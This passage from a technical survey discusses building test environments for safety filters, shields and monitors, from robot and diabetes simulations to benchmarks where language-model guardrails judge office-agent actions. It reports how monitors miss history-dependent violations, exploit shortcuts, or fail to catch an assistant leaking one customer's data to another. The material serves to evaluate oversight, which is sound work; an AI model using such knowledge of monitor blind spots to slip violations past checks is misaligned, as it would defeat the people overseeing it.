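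Kim and colleagues also built a small simulated version, the Thermal Unicycle. A vehicle drives on a plane with a hot disk of radius 0.5 in the middle. Its heat h lies between 0 and 1, and changes at each step of length Δt = 0.05:

h′ = h + 0.03 · Δt inside the disk

h′ = h − 0.06 · Δt outside it

A violation occurs when h exceeds 0.8. The infrared image shows h directly, but the colour image shows a permanent burn mark only after an overheated vehicle has left the disk. The filter trained with both images drove the vehicle out of the disk in time. The colour-only filter stopped the vehicle inside the disk, where it overheated without a burn mark ever becoming visible.

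If these rates are taken literally, a cold vehicle would take 534 steps to overheat, but the training runs lasted at most 100. A designer who reuses the equations should raise the heating rate enough for the vehicle to overheat within an episode.

The same hazard can be built in a gridworld by adding a counter that rises on certain cells and falls on the others. A violation occurs when the counter passes a limit, and the observation leaves the counter out. To stay hidden, the counter also needs a random starting value. If it always starts at zero and rises predictably, an enforcer with memory can work out its value from the path.

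### Dangers that show only when they happen

In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, the arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains count as a violation. A colour image is enough to recognise a spill, but before the spill a full bottle looks just like an empty one. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can tell them apart.

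The researchers trained two world models, one with colour only and one with touch, on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. They then let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times without intervention and checked each model's predictions. The colour-only model had put the probability of failure below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, while the model with touch had done so for only one.

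Lowering the predicted risk at which the colour-only filter steps in can make it safer. Kim and colleagues set each filter's threshold to let through about 12% of spill-causing movements, which gave thresholds of 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both filters allowed 14% of pours. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the colour-only filter 18%. The colour-only filter thus treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so the threshold that made it safer also made it block most of the harmless pours.

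A minimal version has one hidden parameter, whether the bottle is full, which is set by a coin toss at the start of each episode. The actions are "tilt" and "wait", and the observation is the same whether or not the bottle is full, until a full bottle spills. An optional third action, "weigh", takes one step and reveals whether the bottle is full.

A signal that reveals the danger can also come too late. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a monitor cannot observe an error but can observe the recovery mode that the system enters when the error occurs. The notes call such a property monitorable because, from any point, the run can continue in a way that settles whether the error happened. This is enough to detect the error afterwards, but an enforcer has to act before the error to prevent it.

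The designer should therefore record the last step at which a block would still prevent the violation, and count only detections made by that step. Labels for whole episodes are too coarse for this. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of completed agent records, includes dangers with a delayed trigger, but each record has a single verdict and no labels for individual steps. Researchers can use it to test an auditor, but not to determine whether an enforcer would have acted in time.

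### Dangers set up by earlier steps

Suppose an agent may publish a product page only after a manager has approved it. The "publish" action looks the same with or without approval, and the screen just before it may too. The enforcer's sensors can detect the approval, but it happens some steps earlier, so the enforcer can decide correctly only if it has kept a record of earlier steps.

An environment can hide a hazard from the enforcer by accident. In the single-action tests of *OSGuard*, the guard receives the task, the interface just before the action and the action itself, so it cannot see any fact that has left the screen.

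Baheri and Wei offer a way to check whether an enforcer's state omits relevant history. For each state-action pair with enough data, they tested whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. In their file-system environment, they found this dependence in none of 15 pairs. After they deleted the variable recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7. A designer can use this test to confirm that removing a variable has made history matter, but it covers only one previous step, so it can miss a dependence on anything earlier.

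### Dangers missing from the data

An enforcer can also miss a danger that its sensors clearly capture. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can turn left, turn right or go straight. They trained a world model on images of the car, but the data included no runs where the car entered one of the two forbidden regions. When the model predicted the result of driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The model had learned to produce only familiar scenes, so a filter that relied on it classified the manoeuvre as safe.

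A minimal construction has one forbidden region, where the car's vertical position is more than 0.6 from the centre line, and 1,000 recorded runs that never enter it. For software agents, the equivalent is a set of file-system logs, like Baheri and Wei's, that contain none of the harmful sequences.

Seo and colleagues propose treating the model's uncertainty as a danger in itself. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree beyond the randomness each one predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold set on familiar data, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure. In the minimal construction, this filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A filter that only checked whether the predicted state looked unusual identified 56% of unsafe states, because the predictions look normal even when they are wrong.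 When the researchers raised the disagreement threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states identified fell from 95% to 43%.

This test favors the method because the unfamiliar region and the dangerous region are essentially the same, so an enforcer that blocks everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. A fairer environment adds a harmless region that is also missing from the data.

A harder task in the same paper shows that such caution can leave more runs unfinished. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting positions. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of runs. A filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure reduced this to 30%. The filter that also avoided unfamiliar situations reduced it to 20%, but the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that did not separate unfamiliarity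 from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

### Measuring how much an observation reveals

Whether a hazard is hidden is a matter of degree. Kim and colleagues measure it with mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a label. Let Y be the safety label and X the observation:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ P(y) log P(y), which is zero when the label is certain and highest when safe and unsafe are equally likely. H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 for an uninformative observation to 1 for one that determines the label.

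Nobody knows the exact probabilities for camera images, so Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, that outputs a probability Q(Y | X) for each label, and use

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log Q(Y | X) ]

The bound gets tighter as the probe's probabilities become more accurate. The probe was trained on 80% of a set of fresh recordings, its confidence was corrected on another 10%, and the bound was computed on the remaining 10%. For the wax, that left only about four of the 40 recordings for computing the bound.

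In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the safe cases that the probe classifies correctly and the unsafe ones.

| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |

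Accuracy was 0.870 for the colour camera and 0.969 for the infrared camera, but these figures can mislead because unsafe moments are rare. About 90% of outcomes were safe in the held-out wax data that Kim and colleagues used for their prediction test, so a probe that predicted "safe" for every image would be right about 90% of the time, even though its normalised information would be zero.

The invented kitchen from the first section shows the same effect with exact numbers. One pan in five is close to overheating. Under normal light, a probe that classifies solid-looking pans as safe and all others as unsafe is right 91% of the time, and its normalised information is 0.57. Under dim light, its accuracy falls only to 80%, the same as always answering "safe", but its normalised information falls to 0.09.

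In a small environment, the designer knows all the probabilities and can compute the information exactly, without a probe. A low value from a probe may mean either that the image contains little information or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

The choice of label also matters. The colour camera scores 0.962 on the rice task because the label records whether rice has already been spilled. A benchmark can measure whether an observation gives any warning only if Y is the outcome of the action that the enforcer is about to judge. Kim and colleagues approached this by having each world model predict 16 steps ahead. On the rice task, the two models scored 0.988 and 0.991 overall, where 1 is perfect, but the model with touch was right in about 75% of the cases where they disagreed. The overall scores barely reflect this difference because most cases are easy for both models.

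### Matched histories that end in the same action

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of office tasks built around dangers that earlier steps create. Each dangerous record is paired with a harmless one that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent fills in and submits a review form for a marketing partner. The dangerous form combines customers' purchase histories with details that identify them, while the harmless one contains only aggregate figures.

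The benchmark has 100 such pairs, 25 for each of four mechanisms. Harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined, as on the review form. The destination can be wrong, as when an order notification goes to someone other than the verified customer. A required approval can be missing. The agent can also depart from its task, as when a user asks for new banner text and the agent is about to save a change to a different shop setting.

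To build a pair, Cong and colleagues write a workflow that complies with the policy and identify the fact that makes it compliant. They then edit the earlier steps so that this fact changes, and leave the final action alone. A pair is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- The final action looks harmless or ambiguous without the history.
- No single earlier step gives the violation away.
- The relevant facts can be reconstructed from the history and the environment's records.
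- The label stays the same when the wording or order of the steps changes but the facts do not.

Cong and colleagues tested the construction with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the auditor. It detected 9 of the 100 violations when it had only the final action and the policy. It detected 96 when it also had the history and the environment's records and was told to reconstruct the relevant facts before judging. They call the difference in detection rate, 0.87, the State-Reconstruction Gain. In 24 control cases where the action itself was clearly unsafe, the auditor detected every violation under both conditions.

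An auditor that flagged every action of this kind would also have a high detection rate, so Cong and colleagues report Constant-Action Specificity, the share of harmless twins that the auditor passes, which was 0.94. With four other models as auditor, the detection rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.13 from the action alone and from 0.88 to 0.97 from the full record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest detection rate but passed the smallest share of harmless twins, 0.82.

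Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.09 is partly a product of selection, because they wrote the cases so that the final action would look harmless. It shows that they succeeded in hiding the danger, but does not measure how common such dangers are in real offices. The gain of 0.87 also has more than one source, since the full record adds both the history and the environment's records, such as approvals and sensitivity labels. They report that a model that read the whole history without reconstructing the facts did not close the gap.

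Residual risk is the share of dangerous cases in which a violation remains after the guardrail has acted. The table gives the residual risk of the six guardrails tested for dangers visible in a short or local part of the record, dangers visible in the action, and dangers that depend on the history.

| Guardrail | Locally visible | Visible in the action | Depends on history | All cases | Harmless tasks completed |
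|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Rules for single steps | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Rules for the history | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language-model judge | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| GuardAgent | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

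Rules that check single steps removed most of the locally visible danger but none of the danger that depends on history. Rules with access to the history still left 92% of the history-dependent violations in place. GuardAgent, a language-model agent that reasons about the whole record, did best but still missed 39% of them.

The column for history-dependent dangers may be based on fewer cases than the benchmark contains. Cong and colleagues say they used all 100, plus 30 locally visible cases and 24 visible in the action. Weighting the three columns by those numbers does not give the overall figures in their table, but weights of 30, 24 and 24 reproduce all seven figures. If there were only 24 history-dependent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the language-model judge's 0.67 would run from 0.47 to 0.82. The gap between the simple rules and GuardAgent would remain, but smaller differences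 might not.

The auditor also decides whether a violation remains after a guardrail has acted, so its mistakes affect every result in the table. As a check, two people labelled 148 items without knowing the intended answers. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The auditor's kappa with the human majority was 0.88 overall and 0.83 for history-dependent dangers, where it caught 92% of the cases that people judged dangerous and passed 92% of those they judged safe. It was too strict with the locally visible cases, passing only 73% of the safe ones. A simulated environment with ground truth avoids the auditor's errors.

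### Checking for shortcuts

When a dangerous episode and its safe twin end with the same action, an enforcer cannot identify the danger from that action alone, but other differences in the record can still reveal it. For example, if every dangerous episode is longer than its twin, an enforcer can score well by counting steps.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports such patterns in published benchmarks. In a public sample of 576 agent runs from LinuxArena, 176 of them attacks, the attacks tended to use shorter commands. Ranking the runs from shortest to longest average command placed a random attack ahead of a random honest run 91% of the time. In data derived from AgentDojo, a lookup table from tool names to labels scored 0.901 on F1, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score fell to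 0.495 on a domain not used to build the table, and only this second test showed that the table had memorised tool names.

An enforcer may not use a shortcut that exists in the data, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested for this by editing 64 recorded steps. One version reworded a tag that marks outside text, another gave the tools meaningless names, and a third changed only blank space, to measure how much the answers vary without a meaningful change. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard, the share of steps blocked fell by 8.3 percentage points after the tag was reworded and rose by 11.5 points with the meaningless names. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the changes were 0 and 1 point. Every unsafe step stayed blocked, so only the false alarms changed. The reworded tag also made the text's outside origin more explicit, so part of the drop with Haiku may be a reasonable reaction.

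For a small environment, the equivalent check is to train a simple classifier on inputs such as the step number, the starting cell, the names of objects and everything else the enforcer receives except the intended evidence. The classifier should do no better than chance on layouts it was not trained on.

Reviewers who read the cases can miss a pattern that a simple count reveals. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes reveals one customer's details to another. Two language models reviewed and approved all 40 handwritten settings. A count showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, an imbalance that would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Correcting the imbalance invalidated three of Xu's earlier findings.

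### Setting how much the enforcer can infer

Xu's repair also lets the designer control precisely how well a hazard is hidden. For example, the designer can choose two values of the same kind, such as two delivery addresses, and flip a coin to decide which one belongs to the customer. If the assistant then states the wrong address, its reply is identical to one that would have been correct had the coin landed the other way, so an enforcer that sees only the reply can do no better than guess.

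To make the hazard partly visible, replace the wrong value, with probability λ, by one of a different kind, such as a blood type where an address belongs. The best possible balanced accuracy is then ½ + ½λ. This is a special case of a general limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of the enforcer's observations in safe and dangerous cases, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

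In the invented kitchen, wax looks solid in 90% of safe pans and 5% of nearly overheated ones, so TV is 0.85 and the limit is 0.925. In dim light, the percentages are 90% and 60%, and the limit falls to 0.65. Two independent images in dim light raise the limit to 0.725, and five raise it to 0.79. The designer therefore has to compute the limit for the whole history that the enforcer can use.

Knowing the best achievable score makes it possible to distinguish an enforcer that lacks information from one that fails to use it. Xu tested nine language models as monitors. At λ = 0, they all performed at chance, which was the best possible result. At λ = 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was of the right kind scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a separate comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but they remained at chance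 where λ was 0. Testing only at λ = 0 would not have shown that the models were failing to use available information.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor ideal if it assesses risk as well as the observations allow, and cautious if its estimate is never below the ideal one. When each decision depends on a degree of risk, the ideal monitor is the standard of comparison. It can still be wrong about a particular episode, but comparing an enforcer with it separates the enforcer's own errors from those that no enforcer could have avoided. In a small environment, the designer can compute the ideal monitor with the belief update from the first section.

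### Adding safe look-alikes

If everything suspicious in an environment is dangerous, an enforcer can score well by intervening whenever something looks suspicious. Several benchmarks for language-model agents now correct this by including harmless twins, which look just as suspicious but are safe. *SameFact* (2026) has 300 pairs in which the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are identical and exactly one fact about safety differs.

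*AgentBoundary* (2026) builds four versions of each workflow. Two look risky and two look ordinary, and each pair contains one permitted action and one forbidden action. The permitted action that looks risky tests whether the enforcer blocks needlessly, and the forbidden action that looks ordinary tests whether it misses a violation. A grid environment could do the same by painting some harmless cells red and leaving some deadly ones plain, with a separate, reliable cue for the true danger.

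It makes sense to score each pair as a unit, counting a success only if the enforcer blocks the dangerous member and allows the other. An enforcer that blocks everything then scores zero, as does one whose decision depends only on the action. An enforcer that tosses a coin for each member scores 25% on average.

The labels need checking too, since a wrong label makes a correct decision count as an error. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, had to correct five labels in the official checker of the paired benchmark CAPE-Bench and rewrite one ambiguous tool response. It also dropped templates on which the untrained agent almost never took the careful route in the safe version or almost never ended safely in the risky one, which left only 4 of 16 templates for one of the three models. A pair of versions can't test the enforcer if the controller never reaches the point where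 they differ.

### Hazards that leave no trace

If safe and dangerous cases look exactly alike, TV is zero, and any enforcer blocks the same share of both. Such a hazard can't show which enforcer is better at detecting danger. The rice experiment came close to this when the filter ran without touch, allowing 14% of pours from full bottles and 18% from empty ones.

A traceless hazard can still reveal a fault in the environment. If an enforcer reliably does better than chance, the hazard is leaking somewhere.

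It can also test how an enforcer behaves when it has no information. An enforcer that reports a risk should report the base rate, the share of episodes that are dangerous. What it should do then depends only on that rate and on the costs. Suppose a fraction q of proposed actions is dangerous, and a violation costs c times as much as a false intervention. Allowing everything costs q · c per action on average, and blocking everything costs 1 − q. Blocking is therefore better when

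c > (1 − q) / q

If one action in ten is dangerous and the enforcer cannot distinguish it from the others, blocking is worthwhile only when a violation is penalized more than nine times as heavily as a false intervention. Two enforcers can differ on such a test only in how readily they intervene, so the experimenter could probably reverse their order by changing this ratio.

Adding an action that reveals the danger, such as weighing the bottle, lets the test distinguish an enforcer that blocks until the controller has checked from one that blocks forever.

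Enforcers that track every possible state, like the belief-tracking shields described earlier, can sometimes prevent violations even here. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) considers a safe run and an unsafe run that no function of the measurements can tell apart. A monitor that acts on all the states consistent with the measurements stays safe, and interrupts the controller unnecessarily only when the system is near the boundary of the safe region. A test environment shows this benefit only if some episodes stay far from the boundary, where every state consistent with the measurements is safe and the enforcer can let the controller act.

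## Building the distribution shift

An enforcer can handle a hidden hazard well in the conditions its designers expected and still fail when those conditions change. To test for this, an experimenter has to decide what to change, how far to change it and what to hold fixed.

### What can shift

Six parts of the decision process can differ between the conditions engineers expected and those in which the enforcer runs.

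| What shifts | Part of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How often the hazard occurs | Starting states | Half the pans start close to overheating, instead of one in five |
| How the environment responds | Transition probabilities P | The same insulin dose lowers a new patient's glucose twice as much |
| How reliable the sensors are | Observation function O | Dim lights make hot wax look solid |
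| Which controller is used | Source of the proposals | A greedy controller replaces a cautious one |
| The task | Reward R | A delivery drone gets addresses beside tall buildings |
| The episode length | Number of steps T | A controller trained on single days runs for a week |

These shifts cause different kinds of error. In the invented kitchen, suppose that half the pans are now close to overheating, while the lights stay bright. For a solid-looking pan, the true risk is 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 5.3%. The enforcer still computes 1.4%, so it doesn't intervene, although the true risk is above its 5% threshold. After a second solid-looking image, the true risk is 0.31% and the enforcer computes 0.08%, so it underestimates the risk about fourfold in both cases. Dimming the lights was worse, because the enforcer misread every image and its error grew with each one. Experimenters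 can produce such sensor faults by adding noise or bias to the readings or, as in tests of landing monitors, by corrupting camera images.

A new controller, task or episode length can cause violations even if every probability in the enforcer's model stays correct. The δ-shield described earlier kept a random controller within the risk limit but not a greedy one. A new task can lead the system into states that were rare in the enforcer's data. Longer episodes add up more small risks. A certificate like Ray's allows a fixed miss rate per step, so the limit on total risk is seven times as high for an episode seven times as long.

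What the test measures also depends on whether the conditions are new to the controller, the enforcer or both. If engineers built the enforcer with data from the new conditions, the test measures how well it keeps the system safe when the controller performs poorly. If the conditions are new to the enforcer too, the test measures whether the enforcer's own model remains accurate.

### Changes between episodes and within one

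The simplest shift happens between episodes. The experimenter sets new conditions at the start of an episode and keeps them fixed until it ends, so an enforcer that learns as it runs has time to identify what has changed. If conditions change mid-episode, what the enforcer has already learned can cause it to make wrong decisions.

Suppose a robot carries a 1.0 kg load, and the enforcer estimates the load by averaging over all steps so far. After 500 steps, part of the load falls off, leaving 0.4 kg. A hundred steps later, the average is (500 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.4) / 600 = 0.9 kg, more than twice the true load. An average over only the last 100 steps would give 0.4 kg, but its random error would be about 2.4 times as large because it uses a sixth of the data. An enforcer that averages over many steps therefore has an advantage when conditions change between episodes, while one that discards old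 data has an advantage when they change within an episode.

When the distribution changes within an episode, the environment should record the step at which it changes. The experimenter can then count violations before the change, just after it, and once the enforcer has had time to adapt. The step should also vary so that nobody can tune an enforcer to expect the change at a particular moment.

A change within an episode is not a distribution shift if the same pattern occurred in training. For example, a simulated patient's glucose production may rise every morning, but this is not a shift if it also did so in training.

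### Hidden-parameter decision processes

When the shift affects how the environment responds, researchers can describe it with a constrained hidden-parameter decision process. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, the first version of the adaptive-shielding paper cited earlier, define it as a tuple:

(S, A, Φ, P, R, C, γ, P_Φ)

S, A, R and C are the states, actions, reward and cost from before, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Φ is the set of values that the hidden parameter can take. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a value φ from the distribution P_Φ and keeps it fixed until the end. The transition probabilities are now P(s′ | s, a, φ), so the same action can have different results in different episodes. The controller has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its long-run cost per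 step within a limit δ:

lim (H → ∞) (1/H) · E[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀, φ ] ≤ δ

Because φ appears in the condition, the limit applies to each value of φ separately. An average over all values could hide a dangerous one. If φ has ten equally likely values, and one leads to violations at 20% of steps while the others never do, the average is only 2%. A testbed should therefore report results for each value or for narrow bands of values.

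In this model, a shift means that the test draws φ from a different distribution than training did. Suppose the enforcer knows the transition probabilities for every value in Φ. Its belief about φ after several steps is

b(φ) ∝ P_Φ(φ) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, φ)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the product runs over the steps so far. If the test draws familiar values in new proportions, the first factor is wrong, but the evidence in the product can outweigh it. If the test uses a value outside the training range, P_Φ(φ) is zero, and the belief in that value stays at zero however much evidence accumulates. The enforcer then tends to settle on whichever familiar value fits best. An experimenter should report these two kinds of test separately.

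### Setting the ranges, the severity and the control

Kwon and colleagues trained on a range of 0.3 to 1.7 times the normal value and tested on ranges that border it without overlapping. They also used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for which they varied 14 quantities, including friction and limb lengths. The training range for HalfCheetah was 0.7 to 1.3, and the test ranges were 0.4 to 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.6.

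Scaling a parameter from 0.3 to 1.7 times its normal value cuts it by a factor of more than three at one end but less than doubles it at the other, even though both ends are 0.7 from normal. Where the effect depends on the ratio, as stopping distance does on friction, it makes more sense to space the values by a constant factor, as in 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

The ranges also have to stay within what the simulator can handle. Low damping made the simulator unstable in a task where robots drive in circles, so Kwon and colleagues drew the damping for that task only from the upper test range.

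Testing an enforcer at several levels of severity gives a curve that shows whether it fails gradually or suddenly, which a single test range can't show. For friction, the levels could be the normal value, the edge of the training range, a value just outside it and one far outside. Defining the levels by their effect, such as a doubled braking distance, helps because a large change in a parameter may hardly affect safety. The experimenter should set the levels before running any enforcer.

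The unshifted control consists of fresh episodes with conditions drawn from the training distribution. Everything else should match the shifted test, including how much conditions vary between episodes, because variation alone can cause violations. Kwon and colleagues trained six safe-learning algorithms on a simulated robot, once with fixed physics and once with new physics in every episode. The total cost during training was 18.0 with fixed physics and 38.4 with varying physics, even though the algorithms received the exact parameter values as input. Anyone who compared fixed training conditions with variable test conditions would wrongly attribute the effect of variation to the shift.

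### Why to change one thing at a time

Kwon and colleagues changed five physical quantities at once in their main out-of-range tests, drawing most of them independently from either the low or the high range. Five quantities have 32 combinations of low and high, so 100 episodes would contain only about three of each.

In some of these combinations, the changes in friction and gravity offset each other. If grip limits a vehicle's braking, its stopping distance is proportional to 1 / (friction × gravity). With both at 0.15 times normal, the vehicle needs 44 times the normal distance. With friction at 0.3 and gravity at 2.5, it needs only 1.3 times the normal distance. Both cases count as out of range, but the second is much easier than the worst case in training, where both values are 0.3 and the vehicle needs 11 times the normal distance. An average over such episodes is therefore a poor measure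 of how well an enforcer works when grip is poor.

Changing one quantity at a time avoids this problem, but it misses changes that make each other worse. The smallest design that can detect them has four cells: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Suppose violations occur in 1% of episodes with neither change, 3% with a heavier load, 4% with worn tyres and 15% with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 3 + 4 − 1 = 6%. The other 9 percentage points come from the combination.

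### A diabetes testbed with unfamiliar patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies a change of patient, a shift that the controller can't observe directly. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. It covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the controller recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, either of which can be zero. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, while too much makes it low, which is the more acute danger.

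The controller receives a noisy glucose reading, the amounts of insulin and carbohydrate still active, the time, and the next scheduled meal. The hidden parameters are the patient's insulin sensitivity and absorption rates.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained controllers with eight algorithms designed to increase reward while limiting a safety cost. For every combination of age group and form of diabetes, they trained a controller with each algorithm on one patient, in episodes of one simulated day. This gave 72 settings, with three training runs each. They then tested the controllers on the nine other patients in the same age group, in seven-day episodes.

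The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index penalises both low and high glucose. It is zero near 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the target range. The table shows both measures for runs without a shield.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
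|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. For CPO (constrained policy optimisation), the loss was about two and a half hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, improved slightly, but it had already failed on its training patient, so its result doesn't show how well safe behaviour carries over.

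Part of the drop in results could come from the choice of training patient. Every controller learned on patient 1 of its age group. If that patient is easy to treat, results would be worse on the others even if unfamiliarity played no role. Training more controllers on patient 2 and testing them on patient 1 would help separate the two explanations.

The longer episodes are a less likely cause. In a note on their reward measurements, Kwon, Lamp and Feng say that they also ran the training patients for seven days, so the two halves of the comparison seem to differ only in the patient. The conference poster for the study lists longer episodes as a separate test, but the table fills only two of the four cells in the design above, training patients for seven days and new patients for seven days. Without the same measures for one-day episodes, we can't tell whether longer episodes make the controllers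 less safe, or whether they do more harm with new patients.

### What shielding improved and what it made worse

Kwon, Lamp and Feng then added a predictive shield. It combines the insulin doses that the controller favours with every meal size and predicts glucose over the next two hours. If a prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less likely. When glucose is already below 60, it makes emergency carbohydrates more likely and insulin less likely. Between 60 and 80 it switches the predictions off, because small errors near the boundary would trigger needless rescue meals.

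This shield discourages actions without forbidding them. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from an action's score, which is the logarithm of its probability before rescaling. If the controller would otherwise choose an unsafe action 90% of the time and the alternatives carry no penalty, a penalty of 5 reduces that to 5.7%, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%.

The runs without a shield also had some protection, because the simulator rejects insulin when the glucose reading is below 70, rejects meals when it is above 200 and enforces a gap between doses. The shield's gains are therefore improvements over a baseline that already had these rules.

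On new patients, the shield raised time in range by an average of 4.5 percentage points for type 1 diabetes, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one. The largest gains were 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, both for type 2 with a pump, where CPO reached 95.1% time in range. RCPO's gain of 12.7 points in the same group is less certain because its shielded results had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across runs. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points for type 2 without a pump is also less certain because its reported spread is exactly zero, which suggests the figure comes from a single run.

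The comparison shield is rule-based and modelled on commercial insulin pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces carbohydrates when glucose is below 70, and forces insulin when glucose is above 250 unless enough insulin is still active. The table shows results for both shields with PPO-Lag on new patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
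|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Rule-based | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Predictive | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The rule-based shield prevented most low-glucose events but caused many high-glucose ones. It reduced low-glucose events in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and form of diabetes, but also raised the risk index in 23. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trace this to a feedback loop in which forced insulin drives glucose too low and the rescue meal then drives it too high. An experimenter who counted only low-glucose events would have ranked this shield first.

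In patients without a pump, the rule-based shield did better than the predictive one when paired with PCPO. The predictive shield can only reweight what the controller proposes, so it can do little to improve a very poor controller.

The predictive shield also did some harm. In patients without a pump, it made glucose more variable with three algorithms, raising the standard deviation relative to the mean by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Kwon, Lamp and Feng attribute this to rescue meals and see it as a sign that the protection works. But high-glucose events also became more frequent with the same three algorithms. With TRPO-Lag, they rose from 0.7% to 3.6%, while low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%. Here too, the shield reduced one danger while increasing the other, though the tradeoff was much better than with the fixed rules.

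In one experiment, Kwon, Lamp and Feng varied the severity of the shift by having simulated patients follow the recommendations 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Averaged over the eight algorithms, time in range with the predictive shield was 77.8%, 74.7% and 73.5%, respectively, which was 4.9, 3.2 and 3.2 points higher than with no shield. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried four penalties for each algorithm and compliance level and reported results for the penalty that did best in those same runs. Choosing the penalty at full compliance and keeping it at the lower levels would show how well the shield works under an unforeseen change.

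The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test patients were new to the shield. The shield's predictor learned from 15 days of simulated glucose data per age group, and those data may have come from the test patients. If so, only the controllers faced a distribution shift.

The shield's guarantee depends on this predictor's accuracy. The threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above the medical limit of 70. Kwon, Lamp and Feng prove that permitted actions keep glucose at 70 or above for the next two hours with probability at least 1 − α, if the probability that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than the margin is at most α. They set the margin at about twice the predictor's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. On a test set they describe as unseen, however, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children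 with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. In those five groups, the guarantee can hardly hold for a small α unless nearly all the errors are underestimates.

### Conformal prediction and the assumption a shift breaks

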